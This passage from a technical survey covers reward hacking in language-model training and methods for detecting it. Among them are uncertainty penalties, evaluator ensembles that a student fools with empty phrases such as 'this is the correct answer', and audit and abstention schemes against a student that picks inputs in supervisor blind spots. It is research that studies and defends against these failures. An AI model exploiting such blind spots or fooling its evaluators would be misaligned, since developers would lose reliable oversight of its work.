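Several 2026 papers report that penalizing uncertainty helps, although they measure uncertainty differently. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a single reward model. They trained a small network on a language model's typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activity. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtracted its error from the reward. The table shows how often best-of-K selection then chose a correct answer, at the best value of K and at K = 512.

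| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the decline on school mathematics, the only kind of question the experimenters had trained the small network on. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing typical answers, which would not help where a model's typical answer is wrong. The model that wrote the answers also stayed fixed, whereas in training an unusual answer that earns high rewards can become typical. Nobody has shown here that the penalty would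 still work after that change.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tested disagreement itself, mostly in small grid worlds instead of language models. A program moves between squares, some of which are traps that give a tempting reward. The method divides an action's estimated value by 1 plus a weighted sum of the disagreement among five value estimates and the disagreement among three simulated annotators. On a 10 × 10 grid, a program using it visited traps 274 times in the last 100 rounds, 93.6% fewer than the roughly 4,290 visits with a standard learning method.

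The program's average reward was only 1.2, although reaching the goal was worth 10. It may have learned to avoid the traps without often reaching the goal. Singha also assumes that error in the reward rises with uncertainty, so that low uncertainty implies a small error, but shared error violates this assumption.

Research on language models provides some further support. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets. It addresses a weakness in the training algorithm, which compares answers within a group and normally treats all their scores as equally reliable.

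Afrin and Shihab found no clear advantage for a penalty in their own comparison. They had five reward models score 32 answers to each school mathematics question, and compared six ways of choosing an answer on 120 test questions. The mean rule chose a right answer for 12 questions, the worst-case and uncertainty-penalized rules for 13 each, and the best single reward model for 9. The test could have detected only a large difference between the rules, because the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time and gave no right answer to most questions in 32 attempts.

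Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution early in training can lead to more reward hacking later. They used DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter student on preferences, with three strengths of the setting that keeps the student close to its starting point. They then trained each version on the average score of three reward models. Their measure of reward hacking was 31 for the weakest setting, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the strongest.

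This is weak evidence against caution, and it doesn't concern penalties for disagreement. It comes from only three settings and one family of models, and the strength of the first phase also changed the drift penalty in the second. The gap between reward and true accuracy was negative for most of training, which is the opposite of reward hacking by the paper's definition, and the totals count only the moments when the gap was positive.

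### When the student fools the whole panel

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) gives a more direct example of the limit. Rentschler and Roberts trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, with a reward based on the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the student acted as its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued well past that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, because the student had learned to write empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

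The experimenters then added three other models as evaluators, from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, because the student found empty forms of reasoning that most of the evaluators approved.

This happened even though the averaging rule gives a lot of weight to a single evaluator who disagrees. The reward is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities, so three evaluators at 0.9 and one at 0.01 produce the same reward as four at 0.29. An explicit penalty for disagreement, which the experiment did not include, might have delayed the collapse further, but such a penalty has no effect once all the evaluators approve the same wrong answers. In the version with one evaluator, showing it the true answer to 1% of the questions largely prevented the collapse.

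Judges from different companies can also make the same errors. Yue and Vance compared four judges from four laboratories on factual questions. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. The students trained on that vote refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known, so the vote gave little protection. These errors are all rejections of correct answers, and judges may not overlap as much in the wrong answers they accept.

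Disagreement may still help a developer decide which cases to show to people. Formenti and colleagues trained two language models to generate such cases. The first writes a response that should leave little room for disagreement, and the second writes an alternative meant to maximize disagreement within an ensemble of preference models. After training, the two models more often produced comparisons on which disagreement was high and the ensemble's preference was wrong. People could label these comparisons to improve the ensemble.

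It is unclear how much labelling effort this would save. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by an ensemble's uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random. Searching for disagreement also tends to miss comparisons on which all the models make the same mistake.

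## Can anything be guaranteed when the inputs are chosen to mislead?

An audit can reveal a mistake that every member of a panel makes, which disagreement within the panel can't. A developer could therefore use audited cases to learn where the supervisor is competent. Let g(x) be 1 if the supervisor's judgment on input x is right and 0 if it is wrong. (If the supervisor judges the student's answers, x stands for the question and the answer together.) Each audit reveals g(x) for one input, and the developer wants to predict it for the rest.

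The guarantees for confidence thresholds assume that later inputs come from the same source as the audited ones. Here the student picks x, so a useful guarantee has to hold no matter which inputs it picks.

The *conservative agreement rule* offers such a guarantee. The developer lists every pattern that g might follow, called *hypotheses*, and removes those that conflict with an audit. The developer then uses the supervisor's judgment on a new input if all the remaining hypotheses predict that it is right, and discards it if they all predict that it is wrong. If the hypotheses disagree, the developer withholds the judgment or requests an audit. As long as the true pattern is on the list and the audits are correct, the developer never uses a wrong judgment, no matter who picks the inputs.

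Suppose we can measure the difficulty of a question from 0 to 1, and the supervisor is right up to some boundary and wrong beyond it. Audits have shown the supervisor to be right up to 0.62 and wrong from 0.70. The boundary must lie between those points, so the developer uses a judgment at 0.5, discards one at 0.8 and withholds one at 0.66. A student that submits thousands of questions at 0.66 earns no reward for them. If the developer audits one of them, the range where the boundary could lie shrinks by half.

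Now suppose the supervisor is also wrong in a narrow range around 0.3 that no audit has covered. The developer accepts every judgment there, and the student can keep choosing inputs from that range indefinitely. The rule never triggers an audit at 0.3 because all the hypotheses agree there. One audit would reveal the problem, since no single boundary fits both a wrong judgment at 0.3 and a right one at 0.62.

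If the list of hypotheses includes pockets that can be anywhere and have any width, every unaudited question below 0.62 might be in one, so the developer has to withhold them all. If every pocket is at least 0.05 wide, about 20 evenly spaced audits would find any pocket on the scale. But if competence depends on five such scales, the same spacing takes 20⁵, or 3.2 million, audits.

### Learners that may say "I don't know"

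Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this kind of caution into a general framework, known as KWIK after the title. They designed it for settings such as reinforcement learning, where a learner's own behaviour affects which inputs it sees next. An adversary picks the true pattern and every input. The learner either makes a prediction or answers "I don't know", and in the second case it then observes the truth, sometimes with noise. It has to meet two conditions:

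- With probability at least 1 − δ, all its predictions are within ε of the truth.
- The number of "I don't know" answers never exceeds a limit B(ε, δ), whatever the inputs.

For a developer, each "I don't know" is a request for an audit. If there are |H| hypotheses and the audits contain no errors, the agreement rule needs at most |H| − 1 audits, because it requests one only when two remaining hypotheses disagree, and each audit then eliminates at least one hypothesis.

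In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar has one customer who starts fights and another who prevents them. The learner has to predict whether a given group will fight. Ten customers can form 1,024 groups, but there are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 89 times.

The limits are much higher if the observations are noisy, as they are when the same supervisor is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the same input. Li and colleagues' bound for estimating a single probability to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, is ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) observations. Estimating competence on one kind of input to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, therefore takes up to 738 audits.

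Even without noise, a learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" to almost every input. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider a pattern with a single exception hidden among 2ⁿ inputs. Until the exception turns up, any new input might be it, so the learner may have to say "I don't know" 2ⁿ − 1 times, or about a million times when n = 20. A learner that is allowed one mistake can predict that no input is the exception until it gets the exception wrong.

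The same trade-off applies to the difficulty scale. If the boundary has 1,000 possible positions, an adversary can choose inputs so that each audit eliminates only one, forcing 999 audits. Allowing one mistake reduces this to about 45, and allowing two reduces it to 30.

To see why one mistake helps so much, suppose the learner follows the majority of the hypotheses whenever fewer than 32 disagree with it, and otherwise says "I don't know". Each "I don't know" eliminates at least 32 hypotheses, so the learner can say it at most 31 times before its first mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 32 hypotheses, and the agreement rule needs at most 30 more audits to handle those. Sayedi and colleagues reduce the total number of audits from about 60 to 45 by adjusting the cutoff as learning proceeds.

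This saving depends on the learner finding out about its mistake, and a developer who uses a judgment without auditing it does not find out. But a developer who can write questions of any difficulty doesn't have to wait for the student to supply them. Auditing the middle of the remaining gap each time would find the boundary among 1,000 positions in ten audits.

### Looking at the inputs before deciding

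In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) found a way to deal with the pocket at 0.3 without auditing it. The developer audits n inputs from an ordinary source. An adversary who knows the audits, the true pattern and the developer's method then submits n inputs of any kind. The developer looks at these inputs, without auditing them, before deciding which judgments to use.

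The developer has to look at the inputs before deciding which ones to trust the supervisor on. If the developer decides in advance, and the supervisor is wrong on just one trusted input, the adversary can submit that input repeatedly and push the error rate toward 100%. Looking at the inputs helps because repeated or similar ones form a cluster, which the developer can see without knowing the ground truth.

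Suppose the audits nearest the pocket were at 0.28 and 0.33, both found the supervisor right, and 400 of the student's 1,000 questions fall between them. A developer could withhold all the judgments between two neighbouring audits whenever more than ten questions fall there, which here would mean withholding all 400. If there is only one pocket and every audit below 0.62 found the supervisor right, the pocket must lie between two neighbouring audits, so the developer accepts at most ten wrong judgments from it. The rule rarely affects ordinary questions, because a part of the scale that contains many of them would probably contain an audit too.

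Goldwasser and colleagues generalize this idea in an algorithm called Rejectron. Applied to a supervisor, it works as follows:

1. Choose a hypothesis h that fits all the audits.
2. Look for another hypothesis that also fits all the audits but differs from h on many of the submitted inputs. "Many" means more than a share ε of all the submitted inputs, not counting those already withheld.
3. If there is one, withhold the judgments on which the two hypotheses differ, and return to step 2.
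4. If there is none, use h on the inputs that remain.

Each round withholds more than a share ε of the inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the submitted inputs, because otherwise the true pattern would have qualified in step 2. The algorithm also never withholds an audited input, so it seldom withholds other inputs from the same source.

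The agreement rule withholds a judgment if any possible pattern would change it. Rejectron withholds one only if a single alternative pattern would change the verdict on a large share of the student's submissions. It allows a few errors so that many more judgments can be used.

How well this works depends on how flexible the hypotheses are. The usual measure is the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for a single boundary and 2 for a single pocket. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors and the share of ordinary inputs withheld are both at most

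√( (2d/n) × log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ).

The table gives this limit for δ = 5%. The last column is for a linear rule that uses 1,000 numbers, such as a language model's hidden state.

| Audits, and submitted inputs | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 of each | 39% | 86% | no guarantee |
| 10,000 of each | 7.6% | 17% | no guarantee |
| 1,000,000 of each | 0.9% | 2.0% | 20% |

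In Egashira and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, each training step produced 256 answers, so a developer who decided after every step would be in the first row. More audits would not necessarily help. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some sets of hypotheses, no method can do better than a constant times √(d/m), where m is the number of audits or the number of submitted inputs, whichever is smaller. Cutting this limit tenfold therefore takes roughly a hundred times as many audits and inputs.

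Their experiment used images of eight lowercase letters. For each letter, they found one image that a classifier got wrong and added 3,000 copies of it to the test set, each with one pixel slightly changed. The copies made up half of the test set. SelectiveNet, a later method by Geifman and El-Yaniv for training a network to abstain, had an error rate of 77%. That figure apparently covers only the copies, because SelectiveNet was almost never wrong on the ordinary letters in the other half.

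Goldwasser and colleagues also tried a simpler method than Rejectron, training a second model to tell the test images from the training images and rejecting those that clearly came from the test set. At a suitable threshold, this method had a low error rate and rejected few ordinary letters. This was an easy case because near-identical copies are about the most obvious cluster an attacker could produce.

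The guarantee also weakens if no hypothesis fits the supervisor exactly. If the best hypothesis is wrong on a share η of the inputs, no method can guarantee that the error rate and the share of ordinary inputs withheld are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A developer who has to decide on each judgment immediately can't wait for a cluster to form. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a sequence of inputs in which some come from an ordinary source and an adversary injects the rest. The learner never finds out which inputs were injected, but it sees the correct label after each decision. Every mistake counts against it, while an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary. If abstentions on injected inputs also counted, an adversary could force a very large number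 of errors or abstentions, even when the pattern to be learned is as simple as one boundary.

For one boundary, the agreement rule makes no mistakes and is expected to abstain on at most about 2 log T ordinary inputs, where T is the number of inputs. After n ordinary inputs, the latest one can fall in the gap where the boundary could still lie only if it is one of the two closest to the boundary, which has a probability of at most 2/n. Summed over 10,000 inputs, this gives at most about 20 abstentions. The injected inputs can't widen the gap, because the learner sees their correct labels too.

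The agreement rule fails for pockets, because a pocket too narrow to contain any other input could always surround the next input. Goel and colleagues therefore allow some mistakes, as long as the learner learns a lot from each one. Their learner measures its remaining uncertainty by the chance that a few random ordinary inputs could still have any combination of labels. For each new input, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain under each label, "right" or "wrong". If a lot would remain either way, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty, so that a mistake removes much of it.

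In November 2026, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved the way the learner measures uncertainty. A mistake now reduces the measure by at least a quarter. The measure starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1, where β is a setting, so the number of mistakes is at most

d × log(1 + β) / log(4/3),

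and the expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most 2T/β. For one pocket and 10,000 inputs, setting β to 10,000 gives at most 64 mistakes and an average of at most two such abstentions. This holds even if the adversary reacts to everything the learner does.

However, the learner must know the distribution of ordinary inputs. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) point out that the number of samples needed to estimate the necessary probabilities directly would grow like T to a power proportional to d. They also prove that a learner that doesn't know the distribution can't avoid a total error of order √T, even when d is 1.

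Suppose T = 10,000 and the inputs are divided into 100 blocks of 100, with one block, picked at random, being the ordinary one. The blocks are designed so that the learner can't tell which is ordinary and each input has about a 1% chance of being an exception that the learner could not have foreseen. If the learner predicts, it has about a 1% chance of being wrong. If it abstains, there is a 1% chance that the input was ordinary and the abstention counts. Either way, the expected total of mistakes and counted abstentions over 10,000 inputs is of order 100.

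The table shows Blanchard and colleagues' results for three situations, ignoring constant factors. The developer can choose α between 0 and 1 to trade mistakes against abstentions.

| Ordinary distribution | Adversary | Mistakes | Abstentions on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Reacts to the learner | d log T | 2 or fewer |
| Unknown | Fixes injected inputs in advance | T^α | d × T^(1 − α) |
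| Unknown, linear pattern in p features | Reacts to the learner | T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T | p⁵ × T^(1 − α) × log⁵ T |

A student in training counts as an adversary that reacts, so the third row applies when the ordinary distribution is unknown. The bounds in that row are far too large to be useful. With ten features, the term p⁵ log⁵ T is larger than T until T passes a trillion. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) left open whether any learner can do well against such an adversary for every set of hypotheses with a finite VC dimension. A newer result by Blanchard and colleagues also requires extra structure, which linear patterns have.

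These learners also get more information than a developer usually has, because they see the truth after every decision. Blanchard and colleagues cover a version in which the learner sees the truth only when it makes a prediction. A developer usually has the opposite problem, because it is most natural to audit the judgments that the developer withholds, and the truth about the ones the developer uses stays hidden. KWIK fits this arrangement better, as does Rejectron, which needs no audits after the initial set.

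One incorrect audit can also break the agreement rule. If an audit wrongly records that the supervisor failed at 0.3, no single boundary fits the results, so no hypotheses remain. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrects some of the proofs by Goel and colleagues and extends the approach to noisy labels. With noisy labels, the learner has to decide when it has enough evidence to rule out a hypothesis. Heinzler proves limits on mistakes and abstentions for a single boundary when each label has the same chance of being flipped.

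That noise assumption fits few supervisors. If the chance of a flip is 10% everywhere, a supervisor who is right 90% of the time on one side of the boundary must be right only 10% of the time on the other. The assumption doesn't fit someone who knows the easy material and guesses on the rest.

### Small changes to the input

Research on learning to defer has considered a more limited attacker. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, study systems in which the classifier and experts are already trained and only the rejector, which assigns cases, is still learning. The attacker may replace an input x with any x′ within distance γ of x, for example by slightly changing each pixel of an image.

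An attacker may try to send the case to anyone but the best available expert (an untargeted attack) or to a particular expert (a targeted attack), perhaps a partner who earns a fee for each case. Montreuil and colleagues' defence, SARD, trains the rejector against the worst permitted change to each input. For each expert, it considers the change that would most disrupt assigning the case to that expert, and it minimizes a smooth substitute for the resulting loss.

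The guarantee is a form of the consistency described earlier for learning to defer, but it applies under the worst permitted changes. It doesn't certify that any particular case is assigned safely. In Montreuil and colleagues' experiments on classification, regression and a combination of the two, both attacks severely disrupted existing systems, while SARD was much more robust.

An attacker limited to small changes is a much narrower threat than one who can choose any input. If γ is 0.02 on the difficulty scale, an attacker can move a question from 0.5 to anywhere between 0.48 and 0.52 but can't reach the pocket at 0.3. A student, however, can write a completely different answer. Making γ large enough to cover every possible answer would not solve this, because an attacker could then make any case look like any other, and the rejector would have no basis for deciding which cases to reject.

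The attacks also change only who gets the case. Each expert's loss is still formally defined on the original input, so the expert judges as well as before. But a student's polished mistake can mislead the supervisor directly, even if the rejector makes the best possible choice.

### How much is left to supervise?

The guarantees that hold for any kind of input limit abstention only on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a weaker limit for the student's inputs. The share of these that the developer withholds is at most the share of ordinary inputs withheld plus the *total variation distance* between the two sources, which is the smallest share of inputs that must change to turn one source into the other.

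In the earlier example of polished mistakes, training turned 40% of the student's solutions from clumsy mistakes into polished ones, so the distance is 40%. If the developer withholds judgments on 5% of ordinary solutions, the limit for the later student is 45%. That may be acceptable, since most of the withheld judgments would be about the polished mistakes. But if the student has also learned to polish its correct solutions, its work might not resemble the audited solutions at all. The limit is then 100%, and the developer may have to withhold every judgment.

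The developer could widen the list of hypotheses to cover polished work, but a longer list means more audits or more abstention, while a shorter one may leave out the true pattern. If the true pattern is missing, KWIK's limit on "I don't know" answers must still hold, but its accuracy guarantee no longer applies. A developer whose system rarely asks for an audit therefore can't tell from this alone whether the system has learned where the supervisor fails or never had the true pattern on its list.

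## How many checked answers are needed when supervisors cannot vouch for one another?

A developer may have many supervisors whose verdicts cost far less than audits. If most of them are honest and competent, their agreement can expose the others. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, estimate the accuracy of ordinary workers without any audits, even when other workers collude, but they assume that ordinary workers are the majority. If at most half of the supervisors are honest, estimating accuracy without audits can become impossible.

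Suppose ten supervisors judge a student's answers about tax law. Four approve the long answers and reject the short ones, four do the opposite, and two approve everything. We would see the same verdicts whether the long answers are right and the first four supervisors are honest, or the short answers are right and the second four are honest.

More generally, let the truth about each answer be y, which is +1 or −1. A share α of the supervisors is honest and reports y, an equal share reports −y, and the rest report something unrelated to the truth. If we reverse every true answer and swap the roles of the first two groups, every report stays the same. This holds for any α up to one half, even if honest supervisors sometimes make mistakes, as long as the second group deviates from −y equally often. The verdicts alone therefore cannot identify the honest group, whether we combine them with a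 majority vote, a median or the Dawid-Skene model. Bonald and Combes avoid the problem by assuming that workers are better than chance on average, but that assumption fails here because the two groups cancel out.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes a version of this problem for quality ratings, in which dishonest raters copy the honest raters' scores but shuffle which item gets which score. If a tenth of the raters are honest, there could be nine such groups of impostors, each as consistent as the honest group.

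Very little outside evidence can be enough to tell which supervisors are honest. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) splits annotators into two groups using only how often each pair agrees. Identifying the honest group then requires one annotator who is already trusted, or the assumption that most annotators are honest. Audits can also identify it. If honest supervisors are right 90% of the time and mirrored ones 10% of the time, auditing three of one supervisor's verdicts correctly identifies that supervisor's group 97% of the time, and auditing five does so more than 99% of the time. But this assumes that a supervisor who is honest about one subject is honest about all of them.

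### Supervisors who are reliable only in some contexts

*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) drops that assumption. In each round, a learner sees a context x, chooses one of several actions and receives a score from every supervisor. The score is the true reward plus random noise and a bias that depends on the supervisor, the context and the action. With probability p, the learner also gets an audit, which shows whether the action was good. The learner's *regret* is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best action.

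Ghasemi and Crowley state that two versions of this problem can produce identical scores but have different best actions, so no learner can succeed in both without audits. Their printed proof does not appear to show this. With a gap of 0.2 between two actions, the true rewards are 0.6 and 0.4 in one version and 0.4 and 0.6 in the other. The biased supervisors report 0.4 and 0.6 in both. They disagree with the honest supervisors in the first version and agree with them in the second, so a learner could tell the versions apart.

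The mirrored construction fixes the argument by having a share α of the supervisors report the true rewards, an equal share report them swapped, and the rest report 0.5 for both actions. The scores are then the same in both versions, so the learner chooses the first action with the same frequency q in each. It loses an average of 0.2 × (1 − q) per round in the version where the first action is better and 0.2 × q in the other, so in at least one version it loses an average of at least 0.1 per round. If such contexts make up a tenth of 10,000 rounds, the regret in that version is at least 100.

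Their method, CESA-LinUCB, keeps a separate trust model for each supervisor:

1. Estimate the probability that supervisor m is reliable in context x as σ(θₘ · x), where θₘ is a list of weights, one for each feature of the context.
2. Estimate the reward of each action from past scores, giving each score an influence proportional to the trust in its supervisor at the time.
3. Choose the action with the highest estimate, after adding a bonus for actions with uncertain rewards.
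4. If there is an audit, compare each supervisor's score with the result and adjust θₘ. Without an audit, leave the trust models unchanged.

Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the regret over T rounds is with high probability at most

√(T × v/p) + d√T + εT,

where v is the VC dimension of the possible trust patterns, d is the number of features and ε is the largest bias that still counts as reliable. The first term is the cost of learning whom to trust. After t rounds there have been about p × t audits, so the trust models' error rate is at most about √(v/(p × t)), and adding this up over all rounds gives a total proportional to √(T × v/p). Auditing a quarter as often doubles this term. The second term is the usual cost of learning the rewards, and the third comes from biases too small to count.

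The bound may be too optimistic. Ghasemi and Crowley count a loss of at most 1 for each round in which the learner trusts a biased supervisor. But the biased score also stays in the reward estimates and can mislead the learner in later rounds. Their proof does not appear to include this later loss.

Ghasemi and Crowley recognize that trusting a biased supervisor has a lasting effect. Suppose an honest supervisor and a biased one have equal weight, and the biased one scores an action 0.2 too high. The estimate will be 0.1 too high however many scores the learner collects, so its losses can keep growing in proportion to T. Wrongly distrusting an honest supervisor only wastes data. If the learner discards three quarters of its good data, the bound on its regret doubles, but its estimates still approach the truth. Ghasemi and Crowley therefore recommend a cautious threshold for trust. Their argument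 requires that some good data remain in every kind of context, because a learner that distrusts every supervisor on tax law has no data from which to learn it.

The analysis also assumes that contexts come from a fixed distribution and that audits are better than chance at revealing whether a supervisor is reliable in a context. Both assumptions are doubtful while a student is training. By definition, a supervisor is reliable in a context only if its bias is small for every possible action, but an audit tests only the action taken. If the student has so far written only clumsy mistakes, the supervisor will look reliable in audits even on questions where it would miss a polished mistake.

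Ghasemi and Crowley tested CESA-LinUCB with ten simulated supervisors. Two were honest, three told the truth in half of the contexts and inverted the rewards in the other half, and five gave every action a score near 1. A standard learner lost reward at a steady rate, and one that used the median score did worse. CESA-LinUCB's total regret levelled off near 100. With audits in fewer than about 1% of rounds, the trust models failed to settle. Results improved steeply as the audit rate rose to about 5%, then levelled off.

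These results come from synthetic data with a fixed mix of supervisors, so the 5% figure is not a general rule for how much to audit. Ghasemi and Crowley call 80% of the supervisors adversarial, but the five flatterers do not favour any action over another, and three of the others are honest half the time. They describe a learner that uses the audits alone but discuss no results for it, so it is unclear how much the supervisors' scores helped.

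### How long does it take to find a blind spot?

Suppose a blind spot covers 0.1% of cases and the developer audits a random 5% of all cases. The average wait for an audit to land in the blind spot is

1/(0.05 × 0.001) = 20,000 cases,

which include 1,000 audits. A 95% chance of at least one such audit takes about 60,000 cases and 3,000 audits. Lowering the audit rate to 1% leaves the number of audits unchanged but raises the average wait to 100,000 cases.

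The wait gets shorter if the student exploits the blind spot. If training raises the share of cases in the blind spot from 0.1% to 10%, the average wait falls from 20,000 cases to 200. Either way, the student submits an average of 20 cases from the blind spot before an audit catches one. But one failure among many audits looks like an ordinary mistake, so the developer will usually need to see several failures before the pattern is clear.

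*Refereed Learning* (2025) proves a related limit for a checker deciding which of two rival claims is correct. If the claims differ at only one point, randomly chosen examples with known answers don't help until they include that point. A developer who can choose what to audit could instead check a case on which two supervisors disagree, although this misses the mistakes they share.

### Checking groups instead of individuals

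Steinhardt and colleagues show that the developer's work need not grow with the number of raters. They assume that at least a share α of the raters is reliable, while the rest may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. Each rater scores a random selection of items, and the developer wants to find the best ones. The idea has three steps:

1. Group the raters who rank items in similar ways. The reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they should form a cluster containing at least a share α of the crowd.
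2. List all the clusters of at least that size. There can be at most 1/α of them if they don't overlap, or five if α is 20%.
3. Judge a few randomly chosen items personally, and use the cluster that agrees best with those judgments.

Two raters in a large crowd will often have rated none of the same items. The algorithm therefore estimates which items each rater would rank highest, on the assumption that a few patterns explain most of the ratings. It then compares each rater's estimated choices with the developer's own judgments and combines the estimated choices of the raters who match best.

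If there are as many items as raters, the required numbers of ratings are of the order of

1/(β × α³ × ε⁴) for each rater and 1/(β × ε²) for the developer,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here β is the share of items to select, and ε is how far their average quality may fall below that of the best possible selection. If β is 50%, α is 20% and ε is 0.1, the formulas give 200 judgments by the developer but 2.5 million by each rater. The developer's figure is close to the theoretical minimum, while Steinhardt and colleagues think the raters' figure could probably be lower. At present, the result shows that a small number of audits can suffice in principle, but it isn't a practical plan for human raters.

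The guarantee covers only average quality, so individual answers can still be bad. Suppose the algorithm selects 1,000 answers with an ε of 0.05, and a perfect selection would contain only answers of quality 1. Fifty of the selected answers could be worthless, and all 50 could come from the same blind spot. The guarantee also requires reliable raters to rank every pair of items roughly as the developer would. A rater who is competent in everything except tax law meets this condition only if the developer allows more slack, which adds directly to the permitted loss of quality.

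Steinhardt and colleagues have the developer judge items only after all the raters have submitted their scores. This is a useful precaution for audits in general, because it prevents dishonest raters from adapting their scores to the developer's judgments.

Later work calls this approach *semi-verified learning* because it combines a large amount of untrusted data with a small verified set. *A Data Prism* (2017) studies it for yes/no questions and also finds that the number of verified answers need not grow with the number of questions. The number needed depends on the share of reliable workers and on the accuracy and confidence the developer wants.

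In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2023) use the size of the majority to decide when to ask a trusted expert. Suppose that 30 of 100 workers are honest and always right, and the other 70 may be dishonest. If more than 70 workers agree, at least one of them must be honest, so their answer is right. If the majority is smaller, at least 30 workers are on each side. The developer then asks the expert and removes everyone who was wrong, which leaves at most 40 dishonest workers. A second check leaves at most ten, and the 30 honest workers are then the majority.

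Dishonest workers therefore have to answer correctly or risk removal. Zeng and Shen's full algorithm polls random samples of workers and allows for some mistakes by honest workers. If honest workers never make mistakes, the number of expert answers needed grows in proportion to 1/α and does not depend on the number of questions.

Honest workers may make mistakes, but their error rate must be below α/16 on every question, where α is the fraction of workers who are honest. If 30% are honest, they must be right more than 98% of the time, even on the hardest questions. This requirement assumes that honest workers have no blind spots. If they share one, they may all give the same wrong answer, and the algorithm will accept it without asking the expert. Zeng and Shen cite a study in which more than 60% of people wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If the algorithm checked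 that question, it would remove everyone who got it wrong from all the other questions, even those who were excellent judges of chemistry.

### Where should the audits fall?

Which cases are best to audit depends on what the developer wants to learn. To estimate the supervisor's average accuracy, it helps to audit uncertain cases more often, but the developer has to correct for the uneven sampling. In the earlier example of 900 inputs, the supervisor is right on 95% of the 800 easier inputs and half of the 100 harder ones. If half of the audits fall in each group, the raw accuracy will be about 72.5%. Weighting each group's accuracy by its size gives the correct figure of 90%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about audits of cases grouped by confidence.

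The most precise estimate comes from auditing each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. Here, 78% of the audits go to the easier inputs and 22% to the harder ones. This split needs about 31% fewer audits than random auditing for the same precision.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to individual cases. Its method audits cases at random until it has at least 30 human labels, then learns which cases have the most uncertain labels and audits those more often. Every case keeps a minimum chance of an audit, and each audited result gets a weight of 1 divided by that case's chance, so a case with a 2% chance counts 50 times. The confidence interval stays valid however often the developer looks at it, so the developer can stop auditing once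 it is narrow enough.

On a collection of chatbot comparisons, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a chosen precision, while the best alternative needed about 1,100. This reduction of about 21% applies to estimating an average over cases from a fixed distribution. The average doesn't show where the supervisor fails, and the distribution changes while a student is training.

*AURA* (2026) instead tries to correct an AI judge's individual verdicts, choosing which ones to verify as it goes. With about 3% of verdicts verified, it usually did at least as well as methods that had 20% verified.

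To find as many mistakes as possible, the developer should audit where mistakes are common. Suppose a student writes 10,000 answers. The supervisor is unsure about 1,000 of them and wrong on 40% of those. It confidently gives another 500 very high ratings, but the student has found a blind spot, and the supervisor is wrong on 30% of them. It is wrong on 2% of the remaining 8,500. The table shows what 100 audits would find on average.

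| Where the audits fall | Mistakes found | Mistakes found among highly rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7 | 1.5 |
| On low-confidence cases | 40 | 0 |
| On the highest-rated answers | 30 | 30 |
| 40 low-confidence, 40 highest-rated, 20 random | 29 | 12 |

Auditing only low-confidence cases finds the most mistakes but misses all the ones the student is exploiting. Auditing only the highest-rated answers misses wrongly rejected answers and any blind spots that don't produce top ratings. The random audits find few mistakes, but they are the only ones that cover the other 8,500 answers.

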